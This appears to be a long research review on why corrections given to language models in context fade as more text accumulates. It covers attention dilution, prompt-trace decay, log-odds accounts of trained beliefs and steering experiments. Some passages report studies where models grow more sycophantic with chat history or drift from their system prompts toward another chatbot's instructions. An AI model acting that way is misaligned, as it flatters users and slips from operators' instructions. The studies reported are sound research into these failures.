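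A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer. For each of ten survey questions, Geng and colleagues found the sentences in a work that were closest in meaning to the question. They either masked those sentences or gave the model only those sentences. With three conservative works, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases, whether it read the complete text or a version with the 200 closest sentences masked. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broad framing of a work matters more than its specific statements about the question. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it read only the 50 closest sentences, so for this model and these works, a page or two of relevant text had as much effect as the whole work. This supports the hypothesis about content, although it rests on only about 30 cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed too few answers in any version to confirm it.

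### Comparisons that hold length constant

Political and moral opinions might be easier to move than facts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on factual questions after a scripted conversation in which the model appears to endorse the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general science questions. Both sets of questions followed the same conversation, so the conversation's length can't explain the difference.

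But relevance wasn't sufficient, since a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the model's internal representation of facts about the sun. The paper suggests that the model was playing a role set up by the conversation, and that a story labelled as fiction sets up such a role less strongly. A programmer's correction is an ordinary statement of fact, so it is unclear how much of the chakra result would apply to it.

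Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, varied relevant and irrelevant text within one design. They collected two weeks of chats from 38 students, averaging about 34,000 tokens per student. They then asked models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The outcome was how often a model failed to suggest any wrongdoing. Models answered with no context, with a student's real chats, with unrelated chats of the same length, or with a short profile distilled from the real chats. The table gives the increase over no context, in percentage points, for three of the five models:

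| Model | Unrelated chats | Student's chats | Short profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 12 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15 | 25 | no significant change |

The short profiles support the hypothesis, since they affected two of these models far more than tens of thousands of tokens of chat did. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for much of the difference. Chats unrelated to the student had about the same effect on GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the student's own chats, which is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the student's chats or the profiles.

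*ContextEcho* compared real coding sessions with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. The main comparison used a 0-to-3 scale of how closely models kept to their usual assistant manner, and 17 of 23 models differed by at least 0.30 points between the two conditions. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had an effect similar to the original session, while text without content did not. In this study, then, real content mattered more than length, even when it wasn't relevant. Answers to factual control questions barely changed on nearly all models, which suggests that a model's manner can shift without changing its factual answers. The size of the effect depended heavily on which model did the scoring. In a September 2026 extension, Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly shifted at all.

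The topic of a conversation can also affect how far a model drifts from its training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal states during simulated conversations and found that they stayed within the usual assistant range when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

Irrelevant text can also disturb a trained answer when the context contains no correction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which models failed to use answers they had learned in training in more than 60% of cases after reading a passage, whether or not it was relevant. Irrelevant text therefore doesn't always favour the trained answer. It may weaken a correction and also make the model less reliable at giving its trained answers.

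### Repeating a statement is different from adding evidence

If content matters, repeating one claim a thousand times should affect a model differently from presenting a thousand separate arguments. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested repetition in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*. They gave six small models a question followed by an assertion of a different answer, repeated up to 1,000 times. Some answers changed almost immediately, some changed only after many repetitions, and others never changed.

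Hu and colleagues prove, for an idealised model with an unlimited context, that the log odds between the original and the asserted answer approach a fixed limit as the number of copies of the assertion grows. Once the copies hold nearly all of the model's attention, another identical copy hardly changes the information it takes in. Enough copies will change the model's answer if the limit favours the asserted answer, but no number will if it favours the original. An estimate of the limit correctly predicted whether answers would change in roughly 80% to 86% of cases, averaged across the models. The result doesn't apply to a book of varied arguments, where each page can add something new.

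A model's own earlier answers are a form of repetition that can shift its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models make yes-or-no judgments about code, online comments and meals after 5 to 50 earlier judgments in the same conversation. Their judgments shifted by about five percentage points on average, and by no more after 50 turns than after five. Relative to the spread in answers, the shift was about twice as large on questions a model had answered inconsistently without any history as on those it had always answered the same way.

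Temkit concludes that models conform to their earlier verdicts, but the direction of the effect is doubtful. In the two models whose probabilities Temkit measured directly, "yes" became more likely after both mostly negative and mostly positive histories. By the paper's formula, the main results also show fewer "no" answers after mostly negative histories. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that earlier judgments affect later ones than that models repeat them.

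Even supporting text can lower a model's accuracy. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) put a single statement before a factual question. A false statement cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4%. True statements reduced it by less, and the model's own earlier answer also reduced it.

### The missing comparison and what it should show

None of these later studies repeats the experiments of Geng and colleagues on newer models. *BeliefShift* (2026) builds on their work by testing separately whether a model revises a belief because of evidence and whether it drifts under conversational pressure. *DelusionEval* (2026) controls for repetition by separating the number of earlier messages from how often the model has already shown the behaviour being tested.

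A direct test would start by correcting one firm factual belief, then add equal amounts of different kinds of text. After the model changed its answer, the test would continue with irrelevant text. Geng and colleagues questioned their models immediately after the reading or discussion, so their results don't show whether the new answers would have lasted.

For the pandas session, the hypothesis gives these predictions:

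| Text added after the correction | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text, such as essays | `applymap` returns more often in susceptible models. Others continue to write `map`. | Direct but mixed, from Fu and colleagues and He and colleagues |
| Text supporting the trained belief, such as old code with `applymap` | `applymap` returns sooner than with the same amount of irrelevant text. | Indirect. He and colleagues found that cues for the wrong reading lowered accuracy. |
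| Text opposing the trained belief, such as varied new code with `map` | `map` lasts or becomes more likely. Exact copies soon stop adding anything. | Geng and colleagues for opinions, Hu and colleagues for copies |
| The model's own repetitions | Whichever name the model has been writing becomes more likely, with most of the effect after a few uses. | Weak. Temkit found an early effect, but its direction is unclear. |

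## How added text weakens a correction

The small models that Fu and colleagues tested gave their trained answers more often as irrelevant text accumulated, even though such text contains no argument for a trained answer such as `applymap`. The simplest explanation is dilution. Attention shares add up to one, so any share that goes to the filler is unavailable to the correction. Dilution is easy to calculate, but much harder to connect to the model's final answer.

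### The arithmetic of dilution

Models convert attention scores into shares with an exponential formula. If token j has the score s_j and the context has n tokens, then:

share of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

If all the scores are equal, each token in a context of n tokens receives 1/n of the attention, and a correction of 50 tokens receives 50/n. That is 5% in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.05% in a context of 100,000. The correction's scores are the same in both cases, and only the sum in the denominator has grown.

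A correction can keep its share if it scores higher than the filler. If each of its 50 tokens scores d points above each filler token, then:

share of the correction = 50e^d / (50e^d + n − 50)

To keep 5% of the attention at 100,000 tokens, the correction needs an advantage of about 4.7 points. Every further tenfold increase in length requires another 2.3 points, which is the natural logarithm of 10. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same rule for a single relevant token, whose advantage must grow with the logarithm of the context's length. The table applies the formula to three advantages:

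| Score advantage | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 89% | 43% | 7% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 92% |

When the context grows a hundredfold, a correction with an advantage of 10 loses hardly any attention, while one with an advantage of 5 loses most of it. Two models with the same kind of attention could therefore behave very differently at 100,000 tokens.

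However, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *LaPA²* that a fixed passage's share eventually falls in proportion to 1/n as long as its advantage stays below some limit. At 100 million tokens, even a constant advantage of 10 would leave the correction with about 1%.

### Why trained attention can escape

Equal scores describe an untrained model fairly well. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores at individual positions in Pythia-160m, a small research model. The median gap was about 2 before training. After training, it was 17 to 18 in the early layers and much larger in the deep ones. These figures measure the full range of scores rather than any particular passage's advantage, but an advantage of 10 would fit well within the trained model's range.

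Trained models also give much of their attention to the first few tokens of the context, whatever those tokens are. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks because they absorb attention when nothing else is strongly relevant. In a 4,096-token example from *FocuSFT* (2026), a model with ordinary fine-tuning gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context. This figure is an average over all layers, and each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. Such a low average could weaken a correction, but a few heads that score the correction highly may be enough to bring its information into the prediction.

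Some designs make the advantage grow with length by multiplying all scores by a factor based on log n. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. In the paper's simplified model, too small a factor makes attention nearly uniform, and too large a factor makes each token attend only to itself. According to *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), the right factor can grow as log n, the square root of log n, or a power of n, depending on how the competing scores are distributed. Another option is to replace the formula that converts scores into shares of attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that one alternative formula can keep the same attention pattern however much text follows.

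A small share of attention can also be harmless. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) used a memory task in which a model must recall the last bit written among many irrelevant symbols. It points out that dilution does not necessarily change a layer's output. Models rescale their internal states, so a weak signal can survive if nothing else pushes the state in a competing direction. Errors become more likely as the number of written bits grows, because the earlier bits compete with the last one.

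### The fading system prompt

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to connect dilution with behaviour. Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, an instruction that an operator places before a conversation, such as "Always reply in French." To test a chatbot at a given round, they went back to that point in the conversation and replaced the other chatbot's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the reply, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French.

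In 200 conversations with another chatbot, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence to its system prompt still fell by about 10%.

Li and colleagues then tracked how much attention went to the system prompt. The share stayed roughly constant while the chatbot was writing a reply and dropped sharply between one reply and the next. If attention were uniform, the share would fall smoothly with every new token, no matter who wrote it. They prove for a simplified model that a chatbot's own text stays within a narrow range of internal representations set by its system prompt, whereas text from someone else can widen that range.

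They proposed that this "attention decay" contributes to the drift, but acknowledged that they had only found the two to be correlated. The evidence also comes from different models. The drift results are for the 70B chatbot and GPT-3.5, while the attention curves are for a single head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. Pushing attention back toward the system prompt did reduce the drift, which supports their hypothesis. But dilution alone wouldn't make a chatbot adopt its partner's instructions, so the chatbot is also responding to competing text.

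The plateau within replies doesn't always appear, either. Yang and colleagues studied short prefixes that steer the tone or topic of a text, mainly in small, older models. They found that attention to the prefix fell smoothly within a single output, roughly following the 1/n curve. The prefix also lost some control over the text. When they doubled the output from 256 to 512 tokens, the score for matching the requested sentiment fell only from 94.3% to 92.5% in the first half of the text, but from 91.8% to 74.9% in the second half.

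Attention shares are also an unreliable measure of influence. Xiang found that sinks collect attention even though they carry no information specific to the prompt. A system prompt usually sits at the start of the context, where sinks form, so some of the attention that Li and colleagues counted may have been unrelated to the instruction.

### Two prompts and one continuation

Xiang therefore measured how much of a prompt's trace remains in a model's internal states after the model has processed t more tokens. The paper's title refers to the no-hair theorem in physics, according to which a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it.

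Xiang follows two different prompts with the same passage, written by a person, so any difference between the model's states later in the passage must come from the prompts. In one pair, the prompts differ only in whether it was raining or snowing in Paris. If the model wrote its own continuations, the texts would differ too, and that would also change the states. Xiang averages the difference in states over several passages to isolate the prompt's consistent effect.

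The experiments used passages of up to 2,048 tokens and five small models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. The difference shrank roughly as a power law, t^(−α), so a larger α means it shrank faster. Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones.

If α = 0.6, the difference shrinks to 100^(−0.6), or about 6% of its earlier size, as t grows from 100 to 10,000 tokens. Over the same interval, the range of α for trained models leaves 4% to 8%, and the range for untrained models leaves 10% to 40%. A share that fell exactly as 1/t would leave 1%. These figures extrapolate the curve well beyond the 2,048 tokens that Xiang measured.

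The rate of fading hardly depended on how different the prompts were, although a larger difference left a larger trace. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for prompts that differed by one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. If this also holds for corrections, more emphatic wording would strengthen a correction's initial effect without making it fade more slowly.

Trained models lose the trace faster than untrained ones, which is surprising because attention in trained models is much less uniform. Xiang explains this with two paths from the prompt to a later token. The later token can attend to the prompt directly, or it can attend to a token in between whose state already contains some information from the prompt, which is the relay path. In untrained Pythia-160m, the relay path supplied 73% to 97% of the remaining difference beyond the first layer, and this contribution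 barely faded in the deeper layers. Training weakened the relay path within roughly the first billion tokens. In the fully trained model, the contributions of the two paths partly cancel, so we can't say how much of the remaining trace comes from each.

Xiang also tested whether dilution causes the fading by raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens just enough to offset the 1/t decline. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to the beginning of the shared passage lowered α only to 0.53, so most of the effect came from attention to the prompt. This is good evidence that dilution is a cause in this model. But the boost raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%, so the altered model was not working quite normally.

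### What the theorem adds

The theorem itself is an upper limit on the difference that can remain. For a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers, the difference after t tokens is at most

O(P(log t)^(L−1) / t)

Each part has a simple origin:

- P is there because a longer prompt occupies more positions and can receive more attention.
- Division by t is the direct path's dilution, since a fixed number of positions competes with a growing number of others.
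- (log t)^(L−1) comes from relay. The first layer can't relay anything, because at that point the tokens of the shared passage are still identical in both runs. Each of the other L − 1 layers can add one more round of relay, worth at most one factor of log t.
- O( ) means that the formula leaves out a constant. This one depends on the model's weights and can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

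The logarithms matter a good deal at ordinary lengths. The exact bound has L + log t where the short form has log t. For a model with 12 layers, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens cuts 1/t to a hundredth of its earlier value but raises the logarithmic part about fifteenfold, so the bound falls only to about 15% of its earlier value.

The omitted constant is a bigger problem. Xiang states that the bound becomes informative only when t is much larger than P × e^Δ, where P is the prompt length and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With a prompt of 50 tokens and the gap of 17 measured in the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, that product is about 1.2 billion tokens. It is far larger in the deeper layers. At any length used in practice, the theorem is therefore compatible with both almost complete loss of the prompt and almost none. The exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 are measurements,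 and the theorem neither predicts nor contradicts them.

It also assumes that attention scores stay within limits that don't depend on length. It doesn't cover models that multiply their scores by log n or models whose layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens.

### From a fading trace to a changed answer

Suppose a correction's effect on the answer shrank in proportion to the trace. In the earlier pandas calculation, a correction of +5 against a trained term of −2.9 gave `map` a probability of 89%. If the correction contributes +5 after 100 tokens and α is 0.6, it would contribute +0.3 after 10,000 tokens, and the probability of `map` would fall to 7%.

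Current models do far better. The models He and colleagues tested nearly always identified the distant scene with up to 128K tokens of filler, and three of them always acted on it. Evidently the trace and the answer don't shrink together, at least in those models.

This is probably because Xiang's passages are unrelated text from Wikipedia, where knowing whether it was raining in Paris doesn't help a model predict the next word. But a request for a pandas method can produce a query that closely matches the correction. Xiang measured what a model retains from the prompt while processing other text, and a model can retain very little and still retrieve the correction when it becomes relevant.

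Xiang's own test of behaviour also showed a much milder decline. The system prompt instructed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer in French, while the user wrote in English for eight turns. The French share of its replies fell from 90% in the first turn to between 81% and 87% in later turns, and 78% of the 32 conversations stayed in French throughout.

Measurements of a model's output might also follow a different curve. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) compared the probabilities that a model gave to the same poems after different prompts. It models the prompt's influence as declining exponentially toward a level above zero, whereas a power law continues toward zero. The fit covers only token positions 10 to 100, and the paper partly assumed an exponential curve, so the result doesn't establish what happens at 10,000 tokens.

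A model's own text can preserve a prompt's influence after the internal trace has faded. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier given a stretch of text from around token 512 could no longer identify which of two prompts had produced it if the prompts differed only in a detail or in wording. When the prompts were in different languages, the classifier was still right 81% to 84% of the time. Each French sentence makes another French sentence more likely. Similarly, each `map` the model writes is a more recent reminder of the programmer's correction.

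Dilution doesn't explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures in the idiom test well. They showed no clear trend beyond 2,000 tokens of filler, although under uniform attention the scene's share would have fallen by a further factor of about 60 between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens. Perhaps a direct question about the scene makes the model attend to it, while a familiar idiom does so less reliably because it already has an obvious meaning. That would explain why the model could name the scene and still fail to use it, but nobody has measured the attention involved.

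The evidence that dilution can change answers is much clearer when the added text resembles what the model needs. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models find the one document that answered a query among 500 to 10,000 documents, many of them chosen because they looked relevant. Google's Gemini-3-flash picked the right one 95.0% of the time with 500 documents and 16.2% with 10,000 (about a million tokens).

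Gollapudi and colleagues examined the cause in their own model with 0.6 billion weights, which fell from 95.8% to 0.2% on the same task. In the layer where the model usually settled on an answer, the right document's share of the attention output dropped from 0.91 to 0.01. The output remained fairly large but came almost entirely from wrong documents. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, though the model named it for only 19%. A version of the model whose scores grew with the logarithm of the number of documents reached about 17% at the largest size, close to the 20% of a standard search model. This is strong evidence that dilution caused most of the collapse.

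The near-perfect retrieval at 128K tokens is consistent with this. The test by He and colleagues used neutral filler, and a relevant scene can score much higher than that. Gollapudi and colleagues used far more text and filled it with plausible alternatives, which score only slightly lower than the right document. In the programmer's session, the correction would easily outscore unrelated chat, but a pandas file that still calls `applymap` matches the same request almost as well as the correction does.

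## Why strong trained beliefs return first

Two corrections in the same session can lose the same amount of influence, and only one of the old answers may return. Suppose the programmer also corrects the name of a function in a little-known library. `applymap` appeared in a great many training files and the other function in only a handful, so the correction to `applymap` has to outweigh a stronger trained belief. In log odds, the larger the trained term, the less influence a correction can lose before the old answer returns.

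### How much a correction can lose

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Each correction contributes +7 to the log odds when it is fresh. Training favours `applymap` by 99 to 1, which gives a trained term of −4.6. It favours the old name of the little-known function by only 3 to 1, or −1.1. The table shows the probability that the model gives the corrected name:

| Trained belief | Trained term | Fresh correction (+7) | Half the influence (+3.5) |
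|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 for the old name | −4.6 | 92% | 25% |
| 3 to 1 for the old name | −1.1 | 99.7% | 92% |

After the same loss of influence, the model returns to `applymap` in three cases out of four, while the other correction still works more than nine times in ten. The old name becomes the more likely answer once the correction of `applymap` has lost 34% of its influence, whereas the other correction would have to lose 84% for the model to favor the old answer. A modest loss can therefore cause a sudden reversion, but only when the trained belief is strong.

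A contribution of +7 is reasonable. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates how far an ideal reasoner should shift toward an answer that a source proposes. The shift is the log odds that the source is right, plus an amount that grows as a mistaken source becomes less likely to name that particular answer. If a source is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over a hundred wrong answers, the shift is 2.2 + 4.6 = 6.8.

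### Evidence that the two terms add

The sum comes from Bayes' rule. The odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Bigelow and colleagues fitted this version to models that read N examples of a new behaviour:

log odds of the new behaviour = b + γN^(1−α)

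Here b is the trained term, and γ determines how much the examples count. The exponent allows for diminishing returns. An ideal learner would have α = 0 and gain the same amount from every example, while a larger α makes later examples count for less. This α is unrelated to the one in Xiang's power law. The formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted as a probability.

One of their tests resembles a correction. The model reads sentences from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative, but the labels have been switched, so good news might be labelled "negative". Every example contradicts what the model learned in training about the meaning of these words. The models needed many more examples than in the personality tests, but the formula still predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.96.

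Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the new behaviour becomes as likely as the old one:

N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Overturning a strong trained belief takes disproportionately many examples if each new example has less effect than the last. With α = 0.5, for instance, changing the trained term from −1.1 to −4.6 raises the required number of examples about seventeenfold. In the personality tests, the predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and at 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

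The best evidence for addition comes from activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state to push it toward some behaviour. If steering changes only b, it should shift the whole S-curve left or right. Moderate steering roughly did this, but very strong steering drove the answers toward chance.

However, N counts only examples, so the formula does not account for distance or filler, and irrelevant text should not affect an ideal Bayesian reasoner at all. The formula shows how much loss a correction can withstand, but the loss itself needs another explanation, such as dilution. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gives the closest formal treatment of fading evidence. It multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight that depends on its age, and a fitted number determines whether older evidence counts for less, the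 same or more. But the evidence there arrives in successive rounds of a task, so its age is not equivalent to a distance of thousands of tokens of unrelated text.

The simple sum also assumes that the correction leaves the trained term alone. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* relaxes this by letting new evidence change the weight of the prior:

log odds after a claim = (1 + a) × trained term + contribution of the claim

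The value of a depends on the model and the subject area, and a = 0 gives the simple sum. If a were −0.5, a trained term of −4.6 would count as only −2.3 once the model had read the correction. If half of the +7 then remained, `map` would still have a probability of 77%. Models that start with the same odds could therefore differ a good deal in how soon a strong belief returns.

A single probability measured before a correction can't show how much new evidence would change a trained belief. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) illustrates this with the standard example of estimating how often a coin lands heads. If the prior is worth w observations and the person then sees n tosses, the prior has a weight of w / (w + n) in the new estimate. After eight tosses, a prior worth 2 observations has a weight of 20% and a prior worth 72 has a weight of 90%, even if both started from the same estimate.

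### Famous facts and obscure ones

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested trained beliefs of different strengths on current models. It took 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and divided them into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each model read a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In one condition the model saw only that sentence and the question. In another it had already answered the question in an earlier turn. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the false answer, for the least and most viewed groups:

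| Model | Sentence alone: obscure | Sentence alone: famous | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Fame had little effect on any model except Llama when the models were given only the sentence, but it affected every model except Gemini after they had given their own answers.

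The log-odds sum suggests a simpler reading than the paper's, which treats these as two different kinds of situation. The model's earlier answer may subtract a fixed amount from the log odds of the false one. A difference in trained beliefs would then be invisible when nearly every case is a success, and would show up once something pushes the total closer to zero. DeepSeek's figures fit this closely, since its log odds fell by 3.0 for both obscure and famous facts. Llama's fell by 1.2 for obscure facts and 0.8 for famous ones. GPT-5.5 fits less well, with drops of 2.1 and 3.4, but its starting figures rest on one or two failures out of 150, so they are too imprecise to be much evidence either way.

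In the paper's regressions, which use page views to measure fame, the log odds of the false answer after the model's own answer were about 1.7 to 2.3 lower for a subject with a hundred times as many page views. Page views are only a stand-in for the strength of a belief, though. The models initially answered 38% to 60% of the questions wrongly, and some of those answers may have been guesses. In a variant where the prompt only reminded the model of its answer, Llama adopted the false answer in 83% of cases where its own answer had been wrong and 57% of cases where it had been right. The other four models showed no clear difference.

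A more direct measure of strength is how much a model prefers an answer before it sees any document. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, used this measure with questions about scientific papers. They changed the one fact in a paper that determined the answer, then counted how often a model that had answered correctly from the original repeated that answer after the edit. In their formula, the old answer persists with probability 1 / (1 + e^(v−u)), where u is the log odds from the question alone and v is the document's contribution.

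They sorted the questions into quarters by the strength of the initial preference. The model was Qwen3-4B, before and after distillation, a form of training in which a larger model scores the smaller one's output token by token:

| | Weakest preference | Second quarter | Third quarter | Strongest preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 12% | 16% | 21% | 29% |
| After distillation | 17% | 24% | 34% | 49% |

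Old answers persisted more often where the initial preference was stronger, as the formula predicts. Distillation raised the model's accuracy on the unedited papers from 49.0% to 52.4% but made it less responsive to the edits, which a standard accuracy test would have missed. The S-curve partly explains why old answers increased more in some quarters than in others. If distillation had raised the log odds everywhere by the 0.4 seen in the weakest quarter, the share of old answers in the strongest quarter would have risen from 29% to about 38%. It rose to 49%, so distillation apparently strengthened the already strong beliefs more than the others.

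Unusually strong figurative readings would also explain why a few expressions, such as "cold feet", caused most of the misreadings in the idiom test. But He and colleagues recorded only which reading each model preferred without the scene, not how strong the preference was.

### Where the pattern breaks down

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), the largest recent comparison, gave 31 openly available models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Only 17 of the models gave the trained answer clearly more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, how common the country's name was made no difference. Perhaps a model trained on 36 trillion tokens knows even the rarest capitals so well that frequency no longer separates strong beliefs from weak ones. General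 word counts may also be a poor guide to what Qwen's training data contained.

Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question. If this filler only weakened the statement, every model should have become more likely to give the real capital. Ministral-3 Base 3B did, following the statement 39 points less often, and so did Qwen3-4B, at 28 points less often. But Pythia-2.8B followed it 64 points more often. When the researchers moved the statement to just before the question, Pythia-2.8B mostly returned to the real capital, the opposite of what the dilution account predicts.

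The wording of the question had an even larger effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital with the question-and-answer format and no filler, but it did so 95% of the time when the final line began "Of course, the capital of". The trained term is therefore constant only for a fixed wording, so comparisons between strong and weak beliefs need to use the same wording. The prompts didn't use the usual chat format, and the models had at most ten tokens for their answers, so differences this large may not appear in a normal conversation.

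This study varied both the frequency of the fact and the amount of filler, but in separate experiments. No published study seems to have measured both terms of the sum as the context after a correction grows. If equally worded corrections to a strong and a weak belief start with the same contribution and lose it at the same rate, the log odds of the model following each correction should fall along parallel curves, with the curve for the strong belief crossing zero first. If the curves converge or cross, the simple sum is wrong. Until someone runs that test, the claim that strong beliefs return first in long sessions is a reasonable inference from experiments with short contexts.

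### Plausible and implausible contradictions

A correction's effect also depends on whether it is believable. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified questions that a model consistently answered the same way. They then wrote passages that agreed with the model, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, the plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

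GPT-5.2 was told to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge. It was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. A believable claim can therefore move a strong model's answers far from what it learned in training, even when the model has been told to ignore the claim.

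The programmer instead needs a model that uses the correction. When Sun and colleagues told the models to rely only on the passage, every model still did worse when the passage contradicted its trained beliefs, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. But the models did not consistently do better with plausible contradictions than with absurd ones under this instruction. Plausibility seems to matter most when the model isn't told which source to use, or is told to rely on its training. The instruction can matter even more. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer every time when told to use only the document, and 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge.

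A model may also accept a correction but fail to apply it to related questions. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked whether one event would cause another. For example, they told the models that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether heavy rain would help cacti grow. To answer correctly, the models had to accept the premise and combine it with something they had learned in training. Accuracy was at least 90% when the premise agreed with training, 60% to 75% when it added something new, and close to the 50% expected from guessing when it contradicted training. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples helped only slightly when the premise contradicted training.

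These premises were hypothetical, and a model may give more weight to a real correction. Still, the result is a reason to test the consequences of a correction as well as the corrected fact. For example, a model could write `map` every time and still fail to identify that an old test file will break because it calls `applymap`.

### Recall and copying inside the network

Researchers have begun to look for where in the network the trained answer competes with the one given in the context. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into a provisional prediction. In all the model families they tested, these predictions did not clearly favour one answer until the second half of the layers.

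Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, went further and changed the outcome. They recorded the internal states of three small models as they read two kinds of sentence. One kind stated a false answer, for example that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. The other mentioned the Americas for an unrelated reason, such as being a source of garden seeds. The average difference between the internal states for the two kinds was a direction that the researchers could add to or subtract from a model's internal state while it answered.

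Subtracting the direction made the models copy from the context more. This worked at a strength of 3 and at several positions in the prompt, and the text stayed fluent. Making the models recall the trained answer took a strength of 30, made the text less fluent, and worked only at the word that contradicted the trained answer. After this change, Gemma2-2B went from almost never giving the trained answer to giving it in up to 66% of cases. Intervening at the last token of the prompt was too late because the model had already processed the false answer.

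Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, in that it takes less force and does less damage, though the share of answers that changed was no higher. The opposite shift, from copying back to the trained answer, is more informative about reversion. In that shift, attention to the contrary word collapsed, attention to the subject of the question rose, and the trained answer overtook its rival in the later layers, without the trained belief having to become any stronger. Dilution could cause a reversion in the same way, by reducing what the model takes from the correction, but these experiments used very short contexts and a prompt that told the model to copy whenever it could.

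*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines whether the attention heads that seem to support facts work by suppressing copying of any kind, rather than by retrieving facts. Earlier research found a head in GPT-2 that suppresses copying across several datasets. Strengthening such a head would make a model more resistant to both false statements and the programmer's correction. Fouilhé and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that heads which favour the context can start to favour the trained answer when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

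Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately and which many researchers associate with stored facts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites evidence that attention heads can find the relevant passage but fail to carry its information forward, and that feed-forward networks can override that information with trained knowledge. A model with either fault would identify a correction when asked and then ignore it, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did with its idioms.

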